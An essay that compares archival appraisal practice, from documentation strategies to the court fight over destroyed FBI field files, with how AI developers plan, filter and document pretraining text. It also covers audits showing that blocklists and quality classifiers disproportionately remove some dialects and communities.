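Hackman and Warnow-Blewett (1987), in *The Documentation Strategy Process*, turned the proposal into a procedure with forms to fill in. A planning group issues a statement that lists its members, the evidence it used, the information it wanted but could not get, its findings, and the actions it recommends, with someone responsible for each action. The statement might apply for two to five years and includes a target date for the next revision. While drafting it, the group asks which needs go unmet because nobody creates the relevant records, and whether interviews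 or surveys could supply the information afterward. Most of the statement's format would suit a planned data mix with little change.

### Five attempts

Archivists published more hypothetical documentation strategies than real ones. *Documentation Strategy* (Malkmus, 2008) compared five that people had carried out. Two came from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), an umbrella organization for physics societies. The National Historical Publications and Records Commission (NHPRC), a federal body that gives grants to archives, helped fund three of the five.

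| Project | Dates | Funding | Advisers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of Recent Physics (AIP) | 1961–65 | Two two-year National Science Foundation grants and AIP money | Renowned physicists and historians | Persuaded universities to collect physicists' papers; AIP opened a permanent history center |
| Documenting Western New York | 1986–88 | Two-year NHPRC grant | Regional historians, archivists, librarians, legislative aides | Surveyed existing records but never reached a plan |
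| Documenting Metropolitan Milwaukee | 1989–91 | Two-year NHPRC grant | Heads of local archives, subject experts, archivists | Added over 3,000 entries to a national catalog; no shared collecting policy |
| Study of Multi-Institutional Collaborations (AIP) | 1989–2001 | Grants from four bodies, including NHPRC, and AIP money | Scientists, historians, sociologists, archivists, science administrators | Guidelines and a plan for preserving the records of large physics collaborations |
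| LGBT Religious Archives Network | 2000 onward | Three-year start-up grant, then donations | Activists, clergy, historians, archivists, librarians | Online catalog of 175 collections, over 200 biographies, oral histories |

The first physics project had a clear subject, the founders of modern physics, and it was urgent because they were dying and in 1960 only Enrico Fermi's papers were in an archive. The staff used a biographical directory to list about 1,250 important physicists, and the project covered 437 of them. AIP had planned to house the papers itself, but that proved impossible, so its staff spent their time persuading universities to take them. The advisers' fame helped convince administrators who were not scientists. Within two years the project had dropped half its original goals, but it had found a method that AIP could repeat in other branches of physics.

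The planners in western New York had to document everything that people did in six counties. They sorted these activities into fifteen categories borrowed from anthropology. Their advisers knew the region's history, but nobody could know all its records, and the planners had no external standard for when an event or institution was documented well enough. Assembling the advisory board and surveying the records took most of the project's two years.

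Milwaukee's planners were even more ambitious. Each of twelve archives agreed to write a mission statement and a collecting policy, analyze its holdings, and catalog any that remained uncataloged. Together they described 3,659 collections, which would fill nearly six miles of shelf. The grant paid for one half-time archivist. Twelve panels of subject experts also met. The experts did not know how to analyze a collection, so a member of each panel joined the next to pass on what the earlier panel had learned. One participant later compared the project to "a mastodon who'd wandered into the La Brea Tar Pits". After the cataloging was done, the archives declined to sign a common collecting policy.

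The LGBT network began with leaders of gay and lesbian religious groups, who had seen how much history could vanish when so many members died of AIDS. They found that archives already held many of the groups' papers, so they built a website to link the collections. The network did well where its advisers knew people. It had no European advisers at first and found almost nothing from Europe. One token adviser from a community was not enough either, because advisers began to lead only when there were several from the same community. Some potential interviewees refused because they feared the consequences, especially in countries where homosexuality is illegal, and planners should not try to fill the resulting gap in the record without them.

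Malkmus concluded that the method works only when the topic is narrow, the host institution cares enough about it to keep funding it, and the advisers have standing in a community that recognizes itself as one. A series of small projects also works better than one comprehensive project. A related attempt to document "rural change" in the Red River Valley, between Minnesota and North Dakota, failed because residents and experts could not agree on what the phrase meant.

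Five cases are too few to show whether projects succeeded because of these conditions or because of money. The second grant for the first physics project paid for ten times as many staff hours as Milwaukee's grant did. Western New York may have failed because its topic was vague, or because two years and a small grant would not have been enough for any topic of that size. Malkmus found no evidence that anyone had tried documenting a region through small projects with steady funding. The LGBT network, however, produced something useful even though it started with about $40,000 a year and only a loose tie to a seminary.

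Most archivists had given up on the method by then. Malkmus cites Jennifer Marshall's 1996 survey of sixteen archivists, who worked mainly at colleges and universities and had an average of twenty years' experience. Most called documentation strategy impractical because archivists had neither the power nor the money to carry it out. Sixteen people from similar institutions can't represent the whole profession, but their reason fits what happened in Milwaukee.

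### The critics and their answers

Boles (1987), in *Mix Two Parts Interest to One Part Information and Appraise Until Done*, had predicted the trouble. An archive answers first to whoever pays for it and can join a wider plan only after meeting its own obligations. A single stubborn archivist or restrictive funder can end its participation. Boles observed that writing on documentation strategy "presumes archival prosperity" when most archives were poor.

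Samuels had already accepted that an institution's own records came first. Hackman and Warnow-Blewett expected shared analysis to save money because archives would stop keeping the same material. The Milwaukee archives refused to sign a common policy, which supports Boles's view. Twenty-two years later, in *The Origins of Documentation Strategies in Context* (2009), Hackman admitted he had been "overly optimistic" about finding institutions to run such plans, though he had often described the method as experimental.

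This objection has little force against a large AI company, which controls its whole training mix and can pay for new text. It doesn't need to persuade twelve independent archives, which also means that no outside institution can refuse.

Abraham (1991), in *Collection Policy or Documentation Strategy*, called the method a "Holy Grail", an ideal that nobody would reach. Abraham also noted that archivists had turned to documentation strategies partly because archives were full of the papers of elites, yet the method's main success, the physics program, documented a scientific elite made up almost entirely of white men in senior positions. Richard Cox, who reported on the western New York project, had already asked whether archivists didn't need some method for considering these broader questions, even a flawed one. Abraham agreed that many of the steps were worth taking, such as analyzing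 an archive's holdings, writing a collecting plan and learning what neighboring archives collect. But archivists knew to do these things before anyone called them a strategy.

Terry Cook, the Canadian advocate of macroappraisal, admired Samuels and shared her view that research should come before collecting. But in *Documentation Strategy* (1992), he objected to starting from topics such as evangelicalism or the aerospace industry, because planners could choose among thousands of overlapping topics and nothing in the records themselves would determine which mattered most. He called the approach "unarchival". He preferred to start with the official functions of institutions, then use documentation strategies to find the private papers of important people and groups that the institutional records had missed.

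Samuels had by then moved toward this position. Her study of universities began with seven functions, such as conferring credentials and promoting culture. Cook suspected archivists had invented these categories too. Samuels said they came from the literature in which higher education describes and evaluates itself. That origin makes the categories less arbitrary, although universities also describe themselves partly to advertise.

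Angelika Menne-Haritz, who directed Germany's archives school in Marburg, raised the objection that bears most directly on synthetic text. In *Appraisal or Documentation* (1994), she argued that much of the evidence in a file lies outside its wording. A mark on a letter shows that the responsible official saw it, and the order of the papers shows how the work proceeded. Such traces are convincing because officials left them in the course of their work, not to explain themselves to a historian. In Malkmus's summary, she held that archivists who collaborate with creators and users inevitably influence what the record contains, which damages its impartiality and its value as evidence.

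Menne-Haritz cited the East German plan modeled on Booms's ideas as a warning. The plan, approved by university historians and the interior ministry, listed about 500 events that archives should document. One was the growth of reading and studying books as a lifelong habit. An archivist who searches the files for examples of that development has already assumed the conclusion and is looking for support. Booms said that nobody ever used the plan to appraise files, while Menne-Haritz writes that archivists tried and had great difficulty.

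Samuels defended documentation strategy by pointing out that a dance or an oral culture would leave no record unless someone intervened. Cook defended it because he thought archivists had never been impartial, so they could not lose their impartiality by filling gaps in the record.

Cook's answer is too quick, because an archivist's bias in choosing a memo does not change the memo's contents. An interview recorded in 2003 about events in 1955 is sound evidence of what somebody said in 2003, provided the archive records the date, the interviewer and the questions. But if an archivist persuades a committee to keep fuller minutes for historians, the members may start speaking with the minutes in mind, and labelling the minutes cannot recover what they would otherwise have said. Menne-Haritz's objection is strong against influencing how a committee keeps its minutes and fairly weak against recording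 interviews afterwards.

### Writing the text that a corpus lacks

Most of a pretraining pipeline works in the order that Samuels rejected, starting with a crawl and then removing what the developers do not want. A midtraining mix comes closer to her method, because the developers first decide that the model should solve math problems or follow instructions, and then look for text that teaches those skills.

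Developers can go further by generating synthetic text. A developer who wants a model to be honest about its mistakes, for example, can have another model write thousands of stories in which an AI system discovers an error and reports it. The reasoning resembles Samuels's. People have published far more stories about machines that turn on their makers than about machines that accept correction, so a web crawl contains relatively few good examples. In experiments, training on such documents has changed models' behavior.

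However, an oral history fills a gap in the record of something that happened, and the person interviewed can honestly report only what they remember witnessing. A story about an AI system that cooperates with its auditors need not correspond to any event. In this respect it is more like the East German entry on reading habits, since both describe the world as somebody wishes it to be. That is a serious fault in an archive, where readers come to find out what happened, but in training it is the purpose. The story has no evidential value to lose, because nobody offers it as proof that AI systems cooperate with auditors.

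The objection still applies to other uses of the same text. A model learns both facts and conduct from its training text, and thousands of invented news reports about well-behaved AI systems might leave it with a false idea of how such systems have behaved. Obvious fiction should carry less of this risk, as should text that describes how an AI system ought to act without making claims about how any has acted. People also reuse corpora for purposes their makers never considered, as they did with BookCorpus. A linguist who later studies attitudes to AI in a corpus would get the wrong answer if a tenth of the relevant documents came from a developer's own model.

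The developer's tests can also be misleading. Suppose the stories show an AI system refusing to delete a log file, and an evaluator then asks the model whether it would delete one. A good answer may show only that the model has memorized the stories. Evaluators need to know what the synthetic text contained to design a test that differs from it.

Synthetic text therefore needs a label for much the same reasons as an interview does. The label should state which person or model wrote the text, when, on whose instructions and for what purpose, and whether the text describes real events. It has to stay attached to each document, because people copy datasets without the papers that describe them. We cannot use archival theory to decide whether the model should see the label during training. Seeing it might prevent false beliefs, or it might teach the model that the good conduct belongs to one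 genre of writing.

Developers could also follow Samuels more literally and record good conduct that already takes place but rarely reaches the public web, such as hospice nurses telling families that a patient is dying, or mediators calming people who came in shouting. With consent and careful removal of private details, a developer could pay experienced practitioners to write down or reenact such conversations. The results would be evidence of how skilled people act as well as training text. They would also be slow and expensive to produce, which is presumably why developers find it easier to generate stories.

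### "Human values" as a topic

A developer who plans training text to convey human values faces most of the problems that western New York posed as a documentation topic. Human values could cover everything people do, and nothing outside the project indicates when the coverage is sufficient. Western New York had a border, but "human values" is closer to "rural change" because the people who would have to agree on its meaning disagree.

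Choosing advisers is also difficult. Physicists could name the important physicists, with the help of a directory, university appointments and journals. Philosophers know the arguments about values, but nobody has appointed them to speak for everyone else, nor has anyone appointed clergy, lawyers or the staff of an AI company. In a later commentary, Boles called appraisal for an adequate documentary heritage an "unobtainable chimera" until archivists understood how they actually decided what to keep. A developer that cannot explain why its current filters select one document over another is in a similar position when it tries to document values adequately.

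Narrower topics are more promising. A developer could plan text about how an assistant should respond when a user describes suicidal thoughts. Crisis counselors have training materials and professional standards, and they can say what a good response contains and which mistakes are common. Another narrow topic is what an assistant should do when it finds an error in its own earlier work, a situation that engineers, accountants and surgeons have all faced. The planners could finish one topic, test the effect, and apply what they learned to the next, as AIP did with the branches of physics.

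The physics project also illustrates a drawback of this approach. The project was manageable because a profession had already decided who was important, and it inherited the profession's exclusions. A developer who starts with topics that have recognized experts will tend to reach other people's concerns late or never. The LGBT network's experience suggests recruiting several advisers from each neglected community, before the plan is complete and with enough influence to change it. Even then, a finished set of narrow topics would not show how a model behaves in situations none of them covers.

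Samuels conceded that planners can choose topics only by the understanding and values of their own time. Hackman and Warnow-Blewett's revision date is a modest remedy. A developer's plan could also include a revision date and a list of the subjects and communities the developer decided to leave out, so that whoever revises the plan can tell which omissions were deliberate.

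## How archives answer for what they destroy

A list of deliberate omissions helps people who revise a plan, but it gives outsiders no way to object. In the United States, people who object to the destruction of federal records can sue the National Archives. A group of historians, journalists and activists did so in June 1979 to stop the FBI from destroying investigative files with the archivists' approval. Their lawsuit led to what *The FBI Records Appraisal* (Bradsher, 1988) calls "certainly the most extensive and expensive appraisal" by federal archivists.

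### Thirty years without opening a file

The FBI kept its central files in Washington, and each field office kept its own. *Appraisal and the FBI Files Case* (Steinwall, 1986) traces the destruction of field office files to 1945 and 1946, when the National Archives first approved it. The FBI had led archivists to believe that headquarters held copies or summaries of the material. The archivists looked at a few files the FBI picked out, then didn't look at any more until 1978. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director until 1972, did not let outsiders see raw files.

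The archivists kept approving requests anyway. The FBI made little use of these permissions before the mid-1970s. A National Archives official testified that the bureau then destroyed about 717,000 cubic feet of records between October 1976 and September 1978, nearly all from field offices. The FBI's former records chief said the files had been growing by about a cabinet a day and that the bureau needed the space.

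Critics noticed that Congress had strengthened the Freedom of Information Act in 1974, so the public could request these files. An account by one of the plaintiffs, published by the American Historical Association (1980), describes a writer who asked the FBI's office in Mobile, Alabama, for its files on a civil rights lawyer. The office had destroyed them at about the time he asked, which the FBI blamed on human error. A historian who compared headquarters and field files on Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, the couple accused of spying for the Soviet Union, found the field files richer. Critics had also obtained a 1966 memo telling agents to request permission for illegal break-ins on papers marked "Do Not File", so headquarters files clearly did not record everything the FBI did.

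In 1978 the National Archives responded to the criticism by comparing 76 FBI field office files with their headquarters counterparts. It concluded that the field files did not deserve permanent preservation. But FBI staff had selected the files from categories the archivists chose.

The trial judge, Greene, halted the destruction on January 10, 1980, in *American Friends Service Committee v. Webster* (1980), and ordered the FBI and the National Archives to write a retention plan for his approval. The later appeal ruling, *American Friends Service Committee, et al. v. William H. Webster* (Wald, Ginsburg and Van Pelt, 1983), lists three failures Greene found. The archivists had not inspected the files, had not examined the FBI's schedules critically, and had not even made the FBI submit the minimal forms the regulations required. Some officials testified that they could appraise the records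 without seeing any. Greene replied that it "strains credulity" to think such decisions could be made "wholly by remote control".

He was also troubled by how the FBI decided what to send to Washington. Agents forwarded whatever would help headquarters enforce the law and make decisions. Nobody checked whether these records included what a historian, or a citizen the FBI had wronged, would need.

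### Seventeen archivists and 25 million files

More than a year later Greene found that the two agencies had taken no significant action, and he set deadlines, the last of which was November 9, 1981. The National Archives and Records Service's *Appraisal of the Records of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (1981) describes how a task force of 17 met that final deadline. The task force was as large as the division that normally appraised records for the whole federal government, and it began intensive work in March. It faced about 25 million case files, which filled roughly 300,000 cubic feet. The FBI sorted them into 214 classifications, mostly by type of offense, such as kidnapping or bank robbery.

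The archivists took a random starting point in each classification, or group of similar ones, and selected files at regular intervals. They meant the sample to reflect the size of each classification, but under strict proportions many would have had only one file in the sample. So they took at least 35 files from any group with 1,500 or more files, and between 5 and 20 from smaller groups. This time the archivists chose the files, and staff from both agencies pulled them from the shelves together.

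They examined nearly 18,000 files at headquarters, seven field offices and two offices abroad. The National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority* for the task force's own papers gives the count as 16,750 in the regular sample and 900 in supplementary ones. That is about one file in every 1,400. For each file, a reviewer filled in a sheet recording its size, dates, types of document and any use of informants or electronic surveillance. The reviewer also rated its research potential:

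- High: the file was unique and detailed enough to stand alone as a historical source.
- Medium: it added significantly to other sources.
- Low: it was only a modest supplement to them.
- None: it was too routine to be a historical source at all.

A computer combined the sheets into a profile of each classification. Team members used the profiles to write recommendations, which the whole group discussed. Ham (1982), reviewing the report for an archivists' journal, says the group decided by majority vote.

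A statistician supplied a table showing when a sample's results justified destroying a classification of files. Suppose archivists will accept at most a 5 percent risk of destroying a classification in which more than a tenth of the files have historical value. If they sample 35 files, they may destroy the classification only if they find no valuable files. If exactly a tenth of the files were valuable, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.9 to the 35th power, or about 2.5 percent.

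The same sample is nearly useless for finding rare files. If one file in a thousand is valuable, a sample of 35 will include no valuable files about 97 percent of the time. The task force therefore also used its own reading and suggestions from scholars to list about 4,000 exceptional cases to keep regardless of the sample. It wrote 12 criteria for identifying others later.

Only 26.5 percent of the files examined had any research potential. The best single predictor was a file's thickness, and two-thirds of the files were less than a quarter of an inch thick. When the archivists compared field office files with their headquarters counterparts, 60 percent of the pairs received the same rating, and in the rest the headquarters file tended to be rated higher. This partly supports the archivists' old preference for headquarters files. But files with the same rating can contain different documents,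 and more than half of the volume that the task force finally marked as permanent came from field offices.

The court-ordered plan kept about 50,000 cubic feet of files, which was one-sixth of what existed in 1981, or about 5 percent if we include the 717,000 cubic feet already destroyed. The FBI's former records chief had expected the bureau's own program to destroy about 40 percent of its holdings. These percentages have different bases, but the plan clearly didn't save most of the files. It gave the public an account of why most of them could be destroyed, at an estimated cost of more than $500,000, or at least $28 for each file examined.

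The plan kept a sample of files from many classifications. The National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority* that amended the FBI schedule in 1984 labels each sample evidential or informational, using Schellenberg's two kinds of value. The instructions leave the FBI little room to choose files. For example, if a selected file is missing, staff take the next one when the file number is odd and the previous one when it is even.

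Ham expected arguments about the indexes, which held 65 million cards at headquarters and an estimated 200 million in the field. The task force recommended keeping a card only if its file was also kept. That would save a lot of space, but after a file was destroyed, its card might be the only remaining sign that the FBI once had a file on somebody.

### What the appeal court asked for

The appeal court ruled in 1983, while Greene was still considering the plan. It disagreed with him on his most quotable point, holding that the law allowed archivists to inspect an agency's files but did not require it. It also held that they had to examine each proposed schedule critically and reject it if it failed the legal standards. Those standards protected records with enough "administrative, legal, research, or other value", as well as information needed to safeguard the rights of people directly affected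 by the agency.

The FBI's 1975 and 1976 requests were no longer than about 150 words. The 1975 schedule gave as its reason that the files no longer had enough value to keep, which only restates the legal test. The 1976 schedule said that headquarters had originals, duplicates or summaries, but it did not specify which records were only summarized or what a summary had to include. Wald and colleagues found both schedules "wholly deficient".

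A longer schedule from 1977, mainly for headquarters files, did better with the judges, who accepted its five general criteria for permanent files. Greene had thought these too vague. But the judges found that the schedule ignored the legal rights of people the FBI had investigated, gave no adequate reason for discarding "transitory" documents such as teletypes, and exempted 18 classifications from the normal rules without explanation. They also rejected Greene's view that concern about freedom-of-information requests had tainted this schedule, reasoning that records managers could hardly ignore a law that affected their work.

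This standard is modest. The court would not second-guess a reasoned decision to destroy records, so a historian who strongly disagreed with one could still lose a challenge to it.

The judges ruled that researchers who needed the files had standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue, and so did people who believed that the FBI had wronged them and wanted evidence. They rejected the government's argument that nobody outside it could sue because the records laws were housekeeping rules for its own benefit. Agencies left to themselves, the judges observed, have an incentive to dispose of records about their mistakes.

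Greene accepted the schedule on September 9, 1986, more than seven years after the suit began. The National Archives then had to appraise the task force's own papers. It kept the minutes, the court filings, the classification profiles and the database. It approved destroying the original data sheets, and in its current notes it presumes they were destroyed. About 40 percent of the sheets carried reviewers' comments, which nobody had entered in the database. We can still look up how a reviewer rated a particular file, but any comments on it are probably lost.

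Steinwall argues that the archivists lost although they had generally followed accepted practice. One appraiser testified that he had relied on Schellenberg, among other sources, and Steinwall blames a tradition that put the government's needs before the public's. This criticism seems a little unfair to Schellenberg, whose procedure was far more thorough than theirs. In practice the archivists followed Jenkinson more closely, since they let the office that made the records decide what was worth keeping.

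### The routine procedure

Most schedules never reach a judge. An ordinary one goes through five steps:

1. An agency describes groups of its records and proposes how long to keep each group.
2. An archivist at the National Archives studies the proposal, often talks to the agency's staff, and writes an appraisal memorandum recommending which records should be permanent.
3. The National Archives publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and makes the schedule and memorandum available.
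4. Anyone may comment, usually within several weeks.
5. The National Archives considers the comments and may ask for changes. The Archivist of the United States then approves the schedule, and the agency can destroy temporary records when their time is up.

The procedure the appeals court described in 1983 allowed archivists to consult Congress but did not include public comment, which Congress added later.

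A schedule for immigration detention records shows the value and limits of public comments. In 2017 the National Archives published a proposal from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to destroy several kinds of records after fixed periods, including files on sexual assaults and deaths in custody. Thousands of people objected. The National Archives revised parts of the schedule in response, but approved it in December 2019. A watchdog group and historians' associations sued, and in March 2021 a federal judge set the approval aside, holding that the National Archives had not properly considered the records' research value or answered important comments. The comments had given the judge a list of points that the archivists should have addressed.

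### Who can read the reasons

A written explanation is less useful if the public can't get or understand it. *Accounting for Disposition* (Marshall, 2006) drew on visits and interviews in 2003 to compare how the national archives of the United States, Canada and Australia documented their appraisals.

| Country | Who wrote the explanation | Form | Public access to the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
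| United States | An archivist | A memo with no standard format, from a couple of sentences to twenty pages | Open, though newer files might require a freedom-of-information request |
| Canada | An archivist | A research report, up to a hundred pages in the 1990s and limited to twenty from 2001 | After a review under access and privacy laws |
| Australia | Mostly the agency that made the records | A large set of working documents, with no summary | Only with the agency's permission |

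Canadian archivists had to start with a hypothesis about which records best documented a government function, test it, and explain any change of mind. A reader can therefore see what the archivist expected and where the evidence contradicted it, which a bare recommendation would not show.

All three archives published their general policies online, but by 2006 only Australia had also put its newer disposal decisions there. Australians could easily read what their archive had decided, but they had more trouble finding out why than people in the other two countries. Marshall thought the Australian documents were more than adequate for answering a legal challenge. They were less useful to ordinary readers, who would have had to get permission and then work out the reasons from several technical documents.

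Some of the Australian archivists wanted to write plain summaries, while others worried about the cost or feared that a summary would distort the original reasoning. In 2001 the archive asked historians to comment on particular decisions and received useful advice, but one archivist recalled that in the first round the two sides nearly always talked at cross-purposes. A developer who publishes a filter's complete code and thresholds could easily have the same problem, because most of the people affected would not know what to object to.

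Public complaints also prompted archives to explain themselves better. In 1997 the US National Archives faced criticism over the disposal of scientific notebooks from the Naval Research Laboratory. Marshall calls this criticism a major impetus for the Archives' first formal appraisal policy, which it adopted nine years later.

### Changing an earlier decision

Reappraisal saved the Cadet Nurse Corps files, but archivists have argued mostly about reappraisal that leads an archive to get rid of something it had promised to keep.

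Leonard Rapport, an archivist at the US National Archives, argued in 1981 that archivists should ask whether they would accept their older holdings if somebody offered them today. If the answer was no, he saw little reason for the public to keep paying for them. Critics such as Karen Benedict replied that archivists should not do this routinely. A period of little use proves very little about future value, and if each generation of archivists removes what it finds dull, the collection will reflect a series of passing tastes.

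The nurses' files support the critics, since a reviewer in 1970 could have pointed out that hardly anyone had asked for them. But Rapport had a point about money, because an archive that can never discard anything has less to spend on new records. It is safer to reappraise freely when that might mean keeping more, and to require much stronger evidence before destroying anything.

Even an announcement of reappraisal can cause alarm. In 1998 the National Archives of Australia began a project to assess the quality of its holdings, and people in Queensland concluded that the archive was about to destroy them. It held several public meetings in Brisbane before the controversy died down. One archivist told Marshall that people tended to object when they heard a review was coming, before the archive had acted. Early objections are inconvenient for archivists but much better for the records than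 objections made afterward.

The FBI case shows the danger of never reappraising. The government argued that the 1975 and 1976 schedules only reaffirmed the permission granted in 1946 and so needed no fresh scrutiny. The appeal court refused to treat a one-paragraph description from 1946 as a "blank check". Since 1946, Congress had required agencies to protect the rights of people affected by their work, and had given archivists the final decision on disposal. A developer who copies a list of banned words from an older project is relying on a similar permission, perhaps without knowing who wrote the list or why.

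### What corpus builders lack

The FBI's critics could force a new appraisal because federal law required the bureau to preserve certain information and required archivists to check its proposals. Nothing comparable requires an AI developer to preserve the text that a filter removes. Laws on AI training data mainly require developers to disclose information about the data they use.

Most people affected by a filter would also lack standing to sue. Copyright owners have sued developers for including their work, but someone whose writing a filter removed has no obvious claim, and neither does a user who gets worse answers because of the removal. A cautious company's lawyers will therefore worry much more about what goes into a corpus than about what gets left out.

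Some developers publish papers and dataset descriptions that partly serve as written reasons. Many of these would have trouble meeting the appeal court's test. Writing that a classifier removed "low-quality" documents is close to the FBI's statement in 1975 that its files no longer had enough value. Readers can see from a threshold where the developer drew the line, but they would need a reason to understand why text below it was not worth training on and who might disagree.

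Sampling is the easiest part to copy. A developer can draw random documents from everything a filter rejected and have people read them. Reading about 3,000 gives a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example of something that occurs in one rejected document per thousand. That is tedious but feasible, and far less work than the FBI task force did, which included traveling to seven field offices. Someone other than the filter's designers should draw the sample, since the National Archives' 1978 study let the FBI choose the files and convinced few critics.

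Delay before destruction is harder for AI developers to copy. Greene could protect the remaining FBI files because they were still on the shelves. Filtered pages usually survive in the original crawl too, so training is the step worth delaying. A developer could publish its filtering plan and wait a few weeks for comments before training, as the National Archives does before it approves a schedule. No law requires this, and publishing the plan would show competitors how the developer chooses its data.

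## Whose writing the filters remove

A comment period protects only records that someone has already made and kept. The historians who sued over the FBI's files knew the files existed, but most people in the past left very few records that anyone could defend in court. In 1970 the historian Howard Zinn told the Society of American Archivists that archives mainly documented the rich and powerful, and that archivists who considered themselves neutral were helping to keep it that way. F. Gerald Ham, the society's president, complained in a 1974 address that archivists collected whatever historians happened to want at the time, and that nobody took responsibility for whether the result represented human experience.

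In a 1995 book about how the Haitian Revolution dropped out of Western histories, the anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot argued that silence enters history at four moments: when people make sources, when they gather them into archives, when historians retrieve facts to tell a story, and when people decide in retrospect which stories matter. If nobody wrote down an enslaved person's words, an archivist cannot collect them later. Verne Harris, a South African archivist, wrote in 2002 about how officials destroyed many records of apartheid, deliberately or carelessly, and archivists kept only a selection of the rest, leaving researchers with "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver".

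A pretraining corpus also loses text in stages. Only some people write online, a crawler saves only some of their pages, and filters keep only some of those. Small disadvantages compound across these stages. If a group's text is 80 percent as likely as everyone else's to survive each stage, it is about half as likely to survive all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). An audit of a single filter would miss most of that loss.

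### Who writes online, and whose pages the crawler saves

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but most of its editors are men, relatively few live in rural areas, and a small number of people write most of it. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) collects these findings and adds one about OpenWebText, a public imitation of the WebText corpus that OpenAI built from Reddit links. OpenWebText draws on 311,000 web domains, but 1 percent of them supply 75 percent of its documents. The largest contributors are British and American news organizations such as the BBC and the *Guardian*. Developers often use Wikipedia and OpenWebText as examples of good writing when they build filters, so the writing habits of these contributors affect which other pages the filters keep.

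Common Crawl's operators also have to choose what to save, because they cannot save the whole web. Their crawler gives priority to sites that many other sites link to. This is an easy way to avoid spam, but it also favors large organizations over, say, a village newsletter. Because so many developers start from Common Crawl, Desai and colleagues want documentation to cover both its selection practices and those of the corpus builders who use it.

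It is hard to measure which places are underrepresented, since a crawled page seldom identifies its author. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) located the servers behind 175,000 pages of C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from the April 2019 Common Crawl. Just over half of the pages were hosted in the United States. India hosted 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03 percent as many, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers.

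However, a website's server may be in a different country from its owner. A newspaper in Lagos, for example, may well rent a server in Virginia. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages on which website owners describe themselves to infer the country of 6.5 million English-language sites in Common Crawl. India came third, after the United States and Britain. Server locations therefore exaggerate the imbalance, but the United States and Britain still accounted for most of the sites.

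### How a quality classifier works

To filter a crawl automatically, a developer needs examples of text worth keeping. For its 2020 model GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 classifier from its published description. They gathered 240 million words from the same three kinds of source and another 240 million from a random sample of Common Crawl, then trained a simple statistical model to tell the two apart.

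The model gives each word or short sequence of words a weight. The weight is positive if the sequence is more typical of the reference text and negative if it is more typical of the random sample. For a new document, the model adds up the weights of whatever it contains and converts the total, *z*, into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. The developer uses this probability as the document's quality score. Many developers then discard every document that scores below a threshold. OpenAI sampled instead, so a low-scoring document had a small chance of being kept.

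The rebuilt classifier was about 92 percent accurate on text it had not seen, so it is good at recognizing text that resembles the reference text, but it is much worse at recognizing other things people mean by quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no difference in scores between news outlets that fact-checkers rated reliable and those they rated unreliable. For 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the assigned question predicted the classifier's score far better than the examiners' grades did, and essays about advertising scored highest. Prize-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction.

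Many newer classifiers start from instructions instead of reference texts. The developers ask a large language model to grade a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then train a much smaller model to predict the grades, because running the large one on billions of pages would cost too much. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used public corpus, includes only pages that score at least 3.

Both kinds of classifier apply the same rule to every page, but the results can still differ greatly between groups of writers. Suppose two groups each write 1,000 pages, and the second group's pages score slightly lower on average (1.48 against 1.90).

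| Score | Pages by group A | Pages by group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 150 |
| 1 | 300 | 400 |
| 2 | 300 | 300 |
| 3 | 200 | 120 |
| 4 | 100 | 30 |

With a threshold of 1, the developer keeps 900 pages by group A and 850 by group B. With a threshold of 3, the developer keeps 300 and 150, so group B's pages are half as likely to survive. With a threshold of 4, the counts are 100 and 30. A stricter threshold turns a small difference in average scores into a large difference in how likely each group's pages are to survive, although nobody gave the classifier labels showing which group wrote each page.

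Whether this is unfair depends on why group B's extra low-scoring pages score low. If they are advertisements for counterfeit watches, the developer wants them removed. If they are ordinary pages in a style that the reference texts seldom use, the developer is discarding people's writing for a poor reason. An auditor therefore has to find out why pages score low as well as who wrote them.

### The early audits

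C4's builders used a cruder method than a classifier. They deleted every page that contained any word from a list of obscene and sexual terms, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting those terms. By Dodge and colleagues' figures, this removed about 8 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the text, probably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues then used software to estimate each document's dialect. The software was trained on 60 million tweets matched to census data on where they were sent. The blocklist removed 42 percent of pages labeled African American English and 32 percent of those labeled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent of those labeled white-aligned English.

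Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were also especially likely to be removed. The researchers read a sample of 50 pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind the list was supposed to catch, but the harmless ones included discussions of same-sex marriage. When the researchers grouped 100,000 removed pages by topic, only 31 percent fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science and law. The list also misses hateful pages that avoid the listed words. Dodge and colleagues advise against using such lists at all.

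Gururangan and colleagues tested the GPT-3-style classifier by scoring 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. They had enough data on 968 of the schools to compare the scores with school records and the census. Schools in wealthier, more urban and better educated areas scored higher, as did larger schools.

Each effect was modest. A school's average score rose by about one percentage point with each doubling of local home values, each 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees, or each 14-point increase in the urban share of the population. If an area had home values four times as high, a graduate share 34 points higher and an urban share 28 points higher, its school newspaper would score about 6 points higher. By comparison, an opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. The social factors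 together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools, and the sample included only schools that used one company's website template.

Lucy and colleagues covered far more writers. They took the "about" page and one other page from each of 10.3 million sites, and ran ten quality and language filters on the other page. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages under a GPT-3-style classifier eliminated 33 percent of home inspectors' pages and 23 percent of real estate agents' pages. When they kept only the top tenth, 38 percent of news correspondents' pages remained. Results differed between occupations because the classifier was mostly sorting by topic.

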